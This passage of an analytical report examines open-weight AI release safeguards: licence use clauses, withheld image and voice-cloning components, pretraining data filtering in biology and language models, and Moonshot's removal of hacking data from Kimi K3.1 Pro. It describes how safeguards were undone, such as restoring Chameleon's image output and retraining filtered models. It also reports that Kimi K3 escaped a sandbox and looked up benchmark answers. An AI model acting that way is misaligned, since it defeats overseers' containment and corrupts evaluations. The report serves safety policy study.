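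Three days after the Reuters report, Meta said it was making Llama available to US government agencies working on defence and national security, and to contractors including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. This required an exception to the ban on military use. Meta soon extended the exception to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and in 2025 to further allies. The partnerships must have been under discussion before Reuters published the report, so the report may not have caused the change.

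Meta's policy had barred military use by anyone, but Meta waived that rule when it had a political and commercial reason to. Nothing in the licence prevented this, because a developer can always grant someone else more rights. Meta was not necessarily being hypocritical, since someone can sincerely believe that democratic armies should have good AI and that the PLA should not. But a ban that the developer can lift for chosen partners whenever it likes gives outsiders weak evidence of Meta's commitment to safety.

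ChatBIT was probably not very dangerous. Reuters reported that its makers had used only about 100,000 military dialogue records, a small amount for a language model, and it is unclear whether anyone ever put it into service. Meta's argument that its model made little difference to China has grown stronger since. In the coding results Riley reports for October 2026, the Chinese open model Kimi K3 scored 85 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 against 76.4 for Muse Spark Open, and two other Chinese models also beat Meta's. A PLA laboratory that wants a coding model now has little reason to break Meta's licence, because it can get a better one from a Chinese developer.

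### Responsible AI licences

The idea of a licence that forbids harmful uses predates Meta's licences. A group of researchers proposed Responsible AI Licenses, or RAILs, in 2018. BigScience, an international research collaboration, adopted the idea for BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model released in July 2022, and then adapted the licence for other kinds of model. In the preamble, BigScience explains that it took the grant of intellectual-property rights from permissive open-source licences and added bans on specific uses so that the licensor could act against misuse.

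RAILs also require anyone who retrains a licensed model and shares the result to pass on the same restrictions. In principle, the restrictions apply however many times the model is modified.

Licences that restrict how software and models may be used have been popular with developers. In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption for Responsible Licensing of AI* (2024), Daniel McDuff and colleagues estimated that around 40,000 software and model repositories had such licences by the end of 2023. Their examples include BLOOM, Llama 2 and the image generator Stable Diffusion. They counted licences, interviewed people who had chosen them, and grouped similar clauses. They concluded that developers should standardise the clauses, with room to adapt them for fields such as medicine, because a confusing variety of wordings would make the licences less effective.

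That figure measures how many projects display a licence and is weak evidence of how many developers thought hard about misuse. Anyone who publishes a retrained Stable Diffusion has to attach the inherited restrictions, so one decision by the original developer could account for thousands of repositories. The figure also doesn't measure whether people follow the restrictions.

In a large audit of licences, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), James Jewitt and colleagues traced models from Hugging Face into applications on GitHub. In 35.5% of these steps, developers dropped restrictive clauses by putting the application under a permissive licence. Many of them had probably not read the terms. The next user then sees a permissive licence and does not know that some uses are banned.

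Stable Diffusion's original licence forbade using the model to harass or defame people. Will Hawkins and colleagues, in *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), found nearly 35,000 publicly downloadable models that people had adapted to imitate identifiable individuals, many of them built on Stable Diffusion. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022. Of these models, 96% depicted women, and many were apparently intended for making sexual images without consent. Nobody knows how many more there would have been without the licence, but it did not prevent this abuse, which was easy to foresee and took place on public websites.

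### Developers that impose no use rules

Many developers use standard software licences instead. The MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell the material as long as they keep the copyright notice. Apache 2.0 is similar but adds terms about patents. Neither forbids any particular use. OpenMDW, a newer permissive licence written for AI models, also doesn't restrict what the material is used for. Its users must keep the licence text and notices, and they lose their rights if they start a patent lawsuit over the model, according to PyTorch's *The Open Source Legacy and AI's Licensing Challenge*.

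| Model | Licence | Forbidden uses | Commercial condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | MIT | None | None |
| Qwen3 (2025) | Apache 2.0 | None | None |
| Mistral Large 3 (2025) | Apache 2.0 | None | None |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | Modified MIT | None | Label required above 100 million monthly users or $20 million monthly revenue |
| Gemma 3 (2025) | Google's own terms | Yes | None |
| Gemma 4 (2026) | Apache 2.0 | None | None |
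| Muse Glimmer (2026) | Apache 2.0 | None | None |
| Muse Spark Open (2026) | Muse Model License | Yes | Label, and a separate agreement for large hosting companies |

A developer's licence terms can vary from model to model. IntuitionLabs' *Open-Weight AI Model Licenses* (September 2026) notes that several companies release a permissively licensed model and a restricted one in the same family on the same day. Mistral, for example, is known for Apache releases but has also used a non-production licence that prohibits supplying the model commercially. Lambert adds that other prominent developers now set revenue limits so that they can negotiate a share of what hosting companies earn, citing Kimi as an example.

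Two developers dropped the use restrictions from their licences without any sign that they had cut their safety work at the same time. DeepSeek's licence for its V3 model of December 2024 banned military use, but a month later the company released R1 under the MIT licence. Google attached a prohibited-use policy to its earlier Gemma models and reserved the right to restrict use that broke it, but released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0. Both changes made the models easier for businesses to adopt. Google's change does not show that it cared less about misuse in 2026 than in 2025, and its earlier policy was not strong evidence that it cared.

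Meta's two 2026 releases are a better comparison, because the company chose both licences within ten weeks of each other. Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters. In *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026), SiliconANGLE reported that Meta had shrunk it to under 20 gigabytes, so it runs on a personal computer with one consumer graphics card. Muse Spark Open needs far more memory, and Meta demonstrated it on two linked desktop machines with about a terabyte between them.

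Meta attached no forbidden uses to Glimmer, although an ordinary fraudster or spammer would find it much easier to run than the larger model. The larger model is more capable, which could justify stricter rules for the gravest misuse, and hosting companies can make money from it. Meta may plausibly have acted on either reason or both. But if it had thought use clauses were an important defence against everyday abuse, it would surely have attached them to Glimmer as well.

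### The case for use clauses

The better argument for use clauses is that they may restrain careless companies, even if criminals ignore them. A hospital or a railway operator can do real damage without meaning to, but it reads its contracts, and a written ban may stop it from using a model for a task the developer never tested. This argument is strongest for bans on specific lawful uses. It is weak for a general instruction to obey the law, which such companies already have reason to follow.

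Acceptable-use clauses may also shift legal responsibility. If someone sues Meta over harm done with Llama, Meta can point out that it had forbidden the use. The Llama licences also require users to cover Meta's costs if a third party brings a claim over their use of the model. This might push companies to take more care, but it mainly protects Meta. A developer that did no safety testing would have at least as much reason to want that protection, so the clause doesn't help outsiders distinguish careful developers from careless ones.

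A licence has the best chance of affecting how a model is used when a hosting company runs it. Few people own hardware that can run an 816-billion-parameter model, so most users will pay a hosting company to run it for them. Meta named seven such platforms at launch. The price tracker *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed five hosting companies the next day, all charging $1.25 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $4.25 per million of output. These companies can be found and sued, and they have a strong interest in getting Meta's next model. If Meta told one of them that a customer was running a fraud operation, the company would probably act.

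A host might well act against a model even if the licence has no use clause. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher retrained GPT-J, an open model under Apache 2.0, on posts from a 4chan board known for racism and put the result on Hugging Face. Hugging Face disabled downloads after researchers objected. GPT-J's licence did not prohibit what Kilcher had done, and Hugging Face relied on its power over its own site. A use clause helps most when a host is reluctant to act, because the developer can then threaten to end the host's licence.

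The Muse revenue limit may be more useful for safety than the list of forbidden uses. It forces large hosting companies to negotiate with Meta, which could then require them to screen requests for abuse, keep records and close offenders' accounts. Whether Meta does so is not public. If Meta published such conditions and then cut off a paying host for breaking them, it would lose revenue and probably some goodwill among developers, which a company interested only in appearances would avoid.

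Meta gives up much less by writing the clauses. It loses some adoption, since complicated terms put off corporate lawyers, and Lambert considers the Muse licence an unnecessary strategic risk for that reason. But Lambert also observes that licences have not so far decided which models people adopt. The revenue limit and uncertainty over whether Muse's output can be used to train other models probably deter businesses most, and neither protects the public from misuse. A ban on fraud or terrorism drives away practically no legitimate customers, so almost any developer could include one without losing much business.

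## Chameleon in 2024: releasing a model without its image generation

Some developers publish a model without a kind of input or output that they have built, such as drawing pictures or copying voices. The missing ability is called a withheld modality. Withholding it goes further than a licence, which can forbid people to make fake photographs with a model but leaves the model able to make them. In June 2024, Meta published its Chameleon models without image generation. Everyone got the same reduced version, whereas Meta's later restriction on multimodal Llama models applied only to people and companies in the EU.

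### One model for text and pictures

Chameleon handles pictures the way a language model handles text, by predicting a series of tokens. An image tokenizer turns a picture into 1,024 tokens by matching each part of it to the nearest entry in a fixed list of visual codes. A single network reads text and image tokens in one sequence and predicts the next token. To generate a picture, the network produces 1,024 image tokens, and a decoder converts them into an image file. This takes a lot of computation. *Characterizing and Efficiently Accelerating Multimodal Generation Model Inference* (2024) reports that generating a picture took 1,024 steps in its tests, compared with 30 for a caption.

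Many other models that generated both text and images combined a language model with a separate image generator. Chameleon used a single model for both, which Meta thought was easier to build and scale.

Meta described Chameleon in a paper in May 2024. Meta trained the larger version, with 34 billion parameters, on 10 trillion tokens of text, images and code, according to The Decoder. That version outperformed models such as Flamingo and LLaVA-1.5 at captioning pictures and answering questions about them, and came close to OpenAI's GPT-4V. It was about level with Mixtral 8x7B and Google's Gemini Pro on tests of common sense and reading comprehension. Human judges preferred its answers to those of GPT-4V and Gemini Pro on open-ended questions that mixed text and pictures. Meta left questions about charts and infographics out of that comparison, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta just dropped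 an open source GPT-4o style model*.

### What Meta left out

On 18 June Meta (2024) published research-only versions of Chameleon with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters. The public models accept any mixture of text and images but reply only in text. Meta had also given them extra safety training. To download them from Hugging Face, people had to share their contact details and accept a research licence and an acceptable-use policy.

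Meta said it had tried to develop the models responsibly but recognised that "risks remain". It said it was not releasing the image generation model "at this time". It did not name the risks, though fake photographs and sexual images of real people are the obvious candidates, and it did not say what would have to change before it released that model. Meta also hoped that researchers would use the public models to devise new ways of detecting and reducing harm, but this is hard to do for generated images when the public models don't generate them.

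Meta withheld Chameleon's image generation only partially, because it had trained one network to write both text and image tokens. The weights it published for writing text therefore also held much of what the network had learned about composing pictures. Meta also had to release the image tokenizer, because the public models need it to read pictures. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) used that tokenizer to feed images to the published models more than two years after the release. This work would have been impossible if Meta had kept all of Chameleon private.

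Within about three weeks of the release, Chern, Su and colleagues (2024) reported in *ANOLE* that they had restored Chameleon's image output. They warned that they had given it no safety training.

People who wanted Chameleon's image generation could therefore get it anyway, probably with fewer safeguards than Meta would have built. Many users never try to remove a model's safeguards, so the version a developer publishes still matters. By leaving image generation out of the official release, Meta gave up its chance to decide which images that version would block.

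### Voice copying in speech models

Speech developers face a similar choice, because a few seconds of someone's voice can be enough to imitate them. Meta's Voicebox, described in June 2023, could take a two-second recording and read out new text in the same style. It worked in six languages and was trained on more than 50,000 hours of audiobooks. On an English test it got 1.9% of words wrong, against 5.9% for VALL-E, the best earlier model. In *Introducing Voicebox* (2023), Meta cited the risk of misuse and said it was not publishing the model or code for the time being.

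Meta published audio samples and a paper on the method, much as OpenAI had done with GPT-2, so other laboratories could try to build their own version. The paper also described a classifier that could distinguish Voicebox's speech from real recordings. The classifier does little to protect the public while only Meta has Voicebox, but it would become useful if someone copied or leaked the model.

On 3 July 2025, Kyutai, a non-profit laboratory in Paris, released the speech model Kyutai TTS without one of its components. The model speaks in whatever voice it receives as an embedding, a set of numbers that a separate network computes from a ten-second recording. Kyutai (2025) withheld that network "to prevent abuse" and instead provided hundreds of ready-made voices from speech datasets. It also invited people to donate their own voices. In the model card, Kyutai explained that it preferred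 this restriction to a watermark, a hidden signal that identifies generated speech, partly because users of an open model can easily turn a watermark off.

Six months later, Kyutai relied on a licence clause for one model instead of withholding a component. On 13 January 2026 it released Pocket TTS, advertised as "a tiny TTS with any voice you like". The model has 100 million parameters and runs on an ordinary computer processor. According to Kyutai's *Text-to-speech* page, anyone who runs it locally can copy the voice in any recording. The terms attached to Kyutai's *Pocket TTS* forbid cloning a voice without explicit and lawful consent.

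Microsoft at first held back much less. On 25 August 2025 it published VibeVoice-TTS, which can generate up to 90 minutes of conversation between as many as four speakers. Eleven days later, according to the log in Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), it announced that people had used the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent" and that it had removed the code. By then other people had made backups. The log does not describe the misuse. Microsoft's *VibeVoice-1.5B* page was still up in August 2026, and it is hard to see why Microsoft left the weights online if it thought the misuse was serious.

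Microsoft was more careful with its next speech generator, a smaller model for real-time use published in December 2025. According to the *VibeVoice* model card, the company removed the component that would have let users make their own voice embeddings, and added a spoken disclaimer and a hidden watermark to every recording. The model came with ready-made voices, and Microsoft (2025) told anyone who needed a different one to contact its team.

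The French company Mistral left out a similar component in March 2026. Its Voxtral TTS model can adapt to a new voice from as little as three seconds of speech, according to Mistral's *Speaking of Voxtral* (2026). The downloadable version has 20 preset voices, and its model card, Mistral's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, directs people who want other voices to Mistral's online studio. The public weights lack the encoder needed to imitate a recording, so the model returns an error if given one, according to vLLM's guide to running it, *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*.

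### A missing component and a disabled output

Kyutai could withhold voice copying more thoroughly than Meta could withhold Chameleon's image generation, because the network that analyses a new voice is separate from the one that generates speech. The speech network needs an embedding of the voice, but Kyutai can publish embeddings for approved voices without releasing the network that computes them. Someone who downloads the model would have to build a replacement for that network to copy a voice from a new recording. The researchers who restored Chameleon's image output, by contrast, were working with a network that Meta had already trained on images.

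Leaving out a separate component therefore removes an ability more durably than switching off an output the model has already learned, though not permanently. A speech generator has still learned to speak in many voices, and people have reported workarounds for Voxtral. The evidence comes from only a few releases, and outsiders put different amounts of effort into each, so little can be concluded from how long each restriction lasted.

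A developer can withhold part of a model only if the rest works without it. Speech generators can work with a library of stored voices. Chameleon, however, needed its image tokenizer to read pictures, and its text and image abilities shared one network. This unified design, which Meta liked for its simplicity, made image generation harder to remove. A developer building such a model may do better to decide before training what the model should learn, for example by filtering hazardous material out of the training data.

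Withdrawing a component after publication achieves much less than withholding it from the start. Microsoft's removal of the VibeVoice code inconvenienced new users but did not affect the copies people already had.

### Who sold the missing ability

Mistral left voice copying out of Voxtral's public weights but sells it through its hosted version, which charges $0.016 per 1,000 characters for speech. Voice copying is one of the model's best features. Slator's *Mistral Completes Voxtral Speech Stack With Launch of Text-to-Speech Model* reports that, in Mistral's tests, listeners preferred its cloned voices to those of ElevenLabs Flash v2.5, a commercial rival, 68.4% of the time.

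Neither Mistral's announcement nor its model card gives safety as a reason for omitting the encoder. A company that cared nothing about impersonation would also have omitted it to protect its sales, so the omission is very weak evidence of Mistral's safety effort. The omission may still prevent some harm, because Mistral can close the account of a customer who uses its service to impersonate a politician.

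Kyutai's motives are harder to judge. Four of its co-founders started a company, Gradium, that sells voice cloning from a ten-second sample, and the Kyutai TTS model card lists three of them as authors. They may have had a financial reason not to release a good voice copier for free. But Kyutai later released one for free with Pocket TTS, so protecting Gradium's sales was probably not its main aim.

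Kyutai also gave up a valuable feature by withholding voice cloning in July 2025. In a test of how closely cloned English voices resembled the originals, its model scored 77.1%, against 70.3% for Chatterbox and 57.4% for the better of two ElevenLabs models. Only CSM scored higher, at 82.5%. Kyutai ran the test itself, but it had little reason to exaggerate the quality of a feature it was withholding. The omission is therefore moderate evidence that Kyutai cared about consent, though by January 2026 it was no longer a good guide to what Kyutai would publish next.

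Meta gave up less by withholding Chameleon's image generation. The public models were for research only, so adding image output would not have brought in licence fees. Meta may also have thought the images were not good enough. Armen Aghajanyan, who worked on the project, said in May 2024 that the models had finished training five months earlier and that the team had made significant progress since. OpenAI had just announced GPT-4o, a newer model that handled audio as well as text and images. Even a company with no interest in safety might have withheld image generation to avoid being compared with GPT-4o.

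That explanation is plausible but incomplete. Researchers would have welcomed image generation even from an old model, as the quick effort to restore it shows, and Meta would have gained goodwill by including it. Concern about misuse probably played some part, but Meta's stated reason was too vague for outsiders to tell how much. A company that had studied the problem closely would have known how much of the ability remained in the weights.

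Withdrawing the VibeVoice code embarrassed Microsoft, and the company had no obvious commercial reason to do it so soon after launch. This is some evidence that Microsoft responds when it learns of misuse, but also that it prepared poorly, since impersonation and fraud are predictable uses of a convincing speech generator. The December model is better evidence of care, because Microsoft removed the component before anyone could download it.

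### Reversibility and risk

None of these developers committed to keep withholding what it held back. Meta used the phrase "at this time" about both Voicebox and Chameleon, and did not say what would lead it to publish them in full. Kyutai could release a voice copier after six months without breaking a promise. Microsoft initially said it had disabled the VibeVoice repository until it was confident about the tool's use, but now says only that it has removed the code. Outsiders can at least confirm that a component is missing by trying to use it.

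The Chameleon restriction probably did little to protect the public, even in the weeks before outsiders bypassed it. Stable Diffusion had been freely available since 2022, and Chern and colleagues list several earlier open models that could produce images using a separate generator. Kyutai's omission in 2025 also had a limited effect because people could already download other voice-cloning models, such as Chatterbox. The omission may have stopped some casual misuse by people who would have tried cloning a voice only if Kyutai's model included the feature.

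Withholding Voicebox in 2023 probably reduced risk more than withholding Chameleon's image generation did, because Voicebox was clearly better than YourTTS, a voice-cloning model that people could already download. When Meta tested the two on carrying a voice from one language to another, Voicebox got 5.2% of words wrong, compared with 10.9% for YourTTS, and scored 0.481 for voice similarity, compared with 0.335. Publishing Voicebox would have given fraudsters a better tool, but it would also have helped people who cannot speak, a use Meta had suggested.

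## ESM3 and Evo 2: leaving dangerous biology out of the training data

Meta could not cleanly remove image generation from Chameleon because the network had already learned it. Data filtering avoids this problem by removing hazardous material before training, so the model never learns from it. Two biology teams filtered the training data for the ESM3 and Evo 2 weights they intended to publish, and both measured the effect.

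These models learn from proteins and DNA written as text. Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid. A protein language model learns by filling in letters that its developers have hidden, and a genome language model learns by predicting the next letter in a strand of DNA. To do this well, a model has to learn which changes evolution tolerates, so it can estimate whether a mutation will damage a protein before anyone tests it in a laboratory. Some models can also write new sequences.

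This helps people who study diseases or design medicines, but it could also help someone make a virus more dangerous. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) says that experts have worried most about models learning what makes a pathogen virulent, transmissible or able to escape immunity.

### What the two teams removed

The company EvolutionaryScale built ESM3 in several sizes, the largest with 98 billion parameters. It kept the largest model private and published the weights of a 1.4-billion-parameter version, ESM3-open, for non-commercial use.

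In the supplement to *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2025) describe how they filtered the training data for ESM3's open model. They compiled one list of about 4 million viral proteins from UniProt, a public database, and another of about 187,000 sequences from organisms on the US government's list of dangerous agents and toxins. They then deleted all close matches to either list from the training data, which removed 10.6 million sequences. The model was trained on 2.78 billion natural proteins, according to EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, so the filter removed roughly 0.4% of the total.

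Users can also prompt ESM3 with keywords that describe what a protein should do. The team deleted 9,462 of the 68,103 keywords, mostly because of their links to viruses and toxins.

Evo 2 is a genome model with up to 40 billion parameters, built by the non-profit Arc Institute with Stanford University, NVIDIA and others. Its training data contain over 8.8 trillion letters of DNA from across the tree of life. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that they left out every virus that infects eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. They kept bacteriophages, which infect bacteria. This rule is broader than a list of human pathogens, since it also excludes viruses that infect only crops, but it leaves fewer borderline cases.

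### What the filters cost

Hayes and colleagues trained a second model of the same size on unfiltered data, using the same computing power, so comparing the two models shows the filter's effect.

| Test | Unfiltered | ESM3-open |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Predicting the effects of mutations in other proteins | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Predicting the structure of viral proteins | 0.60 | 0.56 |

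The first two rows are correlations with laboratory measurements, where 1 means the model ranked the mutations perfectly and 0 means its ranking was useless. A score of 0.17 is no better than the score of a standard table of how often one amino acid replaces another, which contains no information about any particular virus. The third row uses a different scale, on which 1 is also perfect. The filter hardly affected the ability measured there, probably because viral proteins fold by the same physics as other proteins.

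Evo 2's filter had a similar effect. Brixi and colleagues found no correlation between the model's scores and the measured fitness of proteins from human viruses. When they tried to generate such proteins with it, the results were effectively random.

Leaving viral data out of training also makes a model less useful to virologists. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* announcement lists several uses of the company's earlier models that involve viruses. For instance, BioNTech and InstaDeep adapted one model to monitor mutations in the COVID-19 virus, and it flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them. A team that tried this with ESM3-open would start from a model with almost no information about viral evolution. Black and colleagues add that such limits could slow vaccine design, where speed matters most during an epidemic.

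The loss to virologists is limited because they have other tools. Hayes and colleagues found that even their unfiltered model predicted viral mutations less well than EVMutation, an older statistical method. But EVMutation's availability also limits the safety benefit of filtering, since anyone with bad intentions could use it too.

### Retraining Evo 2

Brixi and colleagues warned that further training might undo their precaution. Black and colleagues tested this by retraining Evo 2 on genomes of viruses that infect humans. They then checked whether it could identify mutations that help the COVID-19 virus escape antibodies, although its training data did not include that virus. The original model did no better than chance. The retrained model did somewhat better, but far worse than an existing specialised tool. On other viruses absent from its training data, its advantage over a control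 model retrained on bacteriophages was not statistically significant.

That is at most a partial recovery, and Black and colleagues tested only prediction, not the design of new sequences. But such retraining is coming to require less skill. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes a person with no expertise in biology who used an AI coding agent to retrain Evo 2 on excluded viruses in a weekend.

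Filtering may also leave some dangerous knowledge in the model. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes tests for this remaining knowledge and for what retraining can restore.

### Deep Ignorance: filtering a language model

Ordinary text is harder to filter than genomes, because web pages have no labels naming the organism. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes the most thorough public attempt to filter it. The team, mainly from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens each. The models differed mainly in how much biology the team had removed from their training data.

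The filter had two stages. In the first, the team used an existing language model to extract technical terms from 24,453 scientific documents on topics related to biological threats. A simple program then searched the training data for these terms and passed any document containing fewer than two, which was about 92% of the main dataset. In the second stage, a small classifier checked whether each flagged document was actually about a hazardous topic. A paper on hospital hygiene might mention pathogens several times and still pass.

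The classifier used about 0.83% as much computing power as training the model. The whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 NVIDIA H100 chips.

The researchers compared a strong filter with a weaker one. The strong filter removed every document the word search flagged, without using the classifier. This came to 8.42% of documents in the main dataset and 9.36% in the last phase of training, which uses more specialised material. The weaker filter treated the main dataset the same way but used the classifier in the last phase, which lowered the share removed there to 4.96%.

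To measure hazardous knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A model can score 46% just by always picking the longest of the four answers, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a second version in which the model rates each answer separately and cannot compare them. On this second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, the filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered model, as intended, but slightly higher than models treated with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's processing of hazardous text.

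The team found no loss of general ability on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and academic subjects other than biology, but conceded that deleting so much text might have effects that standard tests miss.

Filtering did best when the team tried to train the missing knowledge back into the models. Earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps of further training, where a step is one update to the weights. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens about the missing topics. Harmless retraining on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered knowledge. That difference matters for open weights because many people retrain them for ordinary purposes.

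Filtered models can still use information supplied to them, however. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. Someone could therefore recover much of the missing knowledge by connecting such a model to a search engine. Adding circuit breaking helped, but none of the defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document could read it themselves, so the model may add little. That is less reassuring with a capable model, which could explain the document or combine it with many others.

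Filtering also seems to work for limiting a model's knowledge but not for changing its behaviour. Other researchers found that removing toxic text did not reliably make models harder to turn toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because helping with a weapon requires precise facts, which come from a small part of the training data, whereas a model can be toxic without any specific knowledge.

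### What later experiments added

Ten thousand steps of retraining costs little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one of the retraining runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 in rented computing. The estimate assumes the attacker already has the right text. O'Brien and colleagues used a ready-made collection, part of a set of data and tests that cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they think assembling good material may be the real obstacle.

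That obstacle mostly disappears with viruses, because their sequences are in public databases. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, with and without viral data, and then retrained the filtered models on the viral data they had missed. Performance on the two main tests recovered almost completely at every size, and the retraining cost less than $80.

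The same experiments are more encouraging about larger models, where filtering made more difference and retraining costs more. From the smallest unfiltered model to the largest, the correlation with laboratory results on viral mutations rose by 0.196. In models trained without viruses it rose by only 0.071, while both kinds improved by about 0.23 on other proteins. Maiwald and colleagues cite two other 2026 papers that found the effect of filtering also grew with size in language models, one of them in models of up to 5 billion parameters. If the trend continues, filters may hold up better in much larger models, although nobody has shown this. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and data, and a single family, the retroviruses, accounted for most of the lost performance.

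Developers may also be able to strengthen a filter during training. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The researchers removed medical text from the training data, and at intervals they also adjusted the model to make its predictions of such text worse. An attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone to bring a 1-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one. This could matter a great deal if attackers are short of good text. Stronger suppression also made the model's other predictions somewhat worse, though this trade-off improved in larger models.

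### What filtering shows about effort

At $4 per chip-hour, the price Maiwald and colleagues use, the filtering run in *Deep Ignorance* would have cost about $11,500. That is a trivial amount for a large AI company, so the computing bill is almost worthless as a costly signal. The whole expense of filtering is a sunk cost, and most of it is expert time. Experts have to decide which topics are dangerous, label examples, check what the filter deletes by mistake and design a test that a model cannot pass by choosing the longest answer.

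The developer also has to choose a filter before training begins, whereas it can write an acceptable-use policy on the morning of the release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that its filter failed, and might then have to train the model again. A company that starts thinking about safety in the month before launch is too late to filter the training data, so good filtering is better evidence of serious effort than its price suggests.

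Filtering badly takes little effort, though. O'Brien and colleagues published their code, so a careless company could run the keyword search over its data in an afternoon and announce that it had filtered for biological risks. Casper and colleagues mention that the filtering in OpenAI's gpt-oss proved ineffective. The word "filtered" in a model's documentation is little evidence of safety effort unless the developer also reports what it removed and how the model then performed.

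Both biology teams reported test results, but the Evo 2 team's motives are clearer. The Arc Institute gives the model away and released a simple web tool for using it, so it probably did not filter the data to protect sales. The filter made the model less useful to virologists and probably lost the team some scientific credit. EvolutionaryScale offers its larger models through a hosted service, so it had a commercial reason to limit the free one, ESM3-open. It also left out a large set of antibody sequences, separately from its safety measures, and antibodies are valuable to drug companies. But commercial motives do not explain why it removed toxins or paid to train an unfiltered model for comparison.

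Peer pressure is another possible motive. Both teams cited the same community commitments on the responsible use of AI in biology, and Black and colleagues call data exclusion the default precaution for such models. Once every respectable laboratory filters out viruses, doing so shows only that a team follows the custom of its field.

### Whether outsiders can check a filter

The Evo 2 team published its training data along with the weights, so anyone can search the data for viruses that should have been left out. Arc Institute reports more than 48,000 downloads of the dataset in its *Evo 2* anniversary post. For ESM3-open, outsiders have a detailed description of the method and can test the model, but they have to ask EvolutionaryScale for the list of terms it used to choose which keywords to delete. The company let outside experts examine the model before release and reports that they unanimously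 favoured publication.

Developers of large language models rarely allow even this much. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies had mentioned filtering their data, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they knew the filtering had worked. Companies have reasons for secrecy, since training data are commercially valuable and may expose them to copyright claims. An attacker could also use a full list of deleted documents to find dangerous material.

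With open weights, outsiders can get round this by retraining the model on a harmless stand-in for the missing subject and measuring how quickly it improves. If its scores jump within a few hundred steps, the original training data probably covered the subject, and the developer only trained the model not to reveal it. Slow improvement is consistent with a real gap in the data, but it doesn't prove that the developer created the gap on purpose, because a model that is bad at biology in general would also learn slowly. To distinguish the two, outsiders need a version trained on unfiltered data, which only the developer can easily provide. Releasing a small pair of models, one trained with the filter and one without, would be a reasonable compromise.

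This test works best when the dangerous knowledge is separate from the useful knowledge. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need to know many of the same things. That question applies directly to Moonshot's decision to remove cyber-attack data from Kimi K3.1 Pro.

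## Kimi K3.1 Pro in 2026: removing cyber-attack data and delaying the weights

The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI makes the Kimi models, which are among the best open models for programming, a skill that overlaps heavily with hacking. Before publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro in 2026, the company removed hacking material from part of the training and reported how much difference this made.

### From K3 to K3.1 Pro

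By 17 July 2026, Moonshot was promoting its previous model, the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, at a conference in Shanghai. Six days later, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). They used ExploitBench, which gives a model a known flaw in a program and measures how well it can write code to exploit it. According to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026), K3 scored 32.2%, while leading US models averaged 76.2%.

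Forty-one of the tasks involved V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target machine, on any of them. The strongest comparison models achieved it on an average of 20. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

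K3 was still a step up for open models. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that it kept track of long attacks and recovered from failed approaches more consistently than GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.AI. Moonshot had published K3's weights by 27 July, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that in August K3 escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software, and looked up a benchmark's answers online.

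Moonshot AI announced K3.1 Pro on 24 October, Beijing time, and made it available at once through its apps and API. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the weights by 4 November. They were on Hugging Face by 8 a.m. on 5 November in Beijing, when it was still the 4th in America, so Moonshot missed its deadline by at most a few hours.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face lists a custom licence named after the model. Moonshot's licence for K3 mostly sets commercial terms. A company that sells access to K3 needs a separate agreement once it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over 12 months, and very large products must display the name "Kimi K3". The licence requires users to obey the law but doesn't list forbidden uses. If Moonshot took the same approach with K3.1 Pro, it relied on removing cyber-attack data from the training data, rather than on licence terms,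 to limit hacking.

### What Moonshot removed

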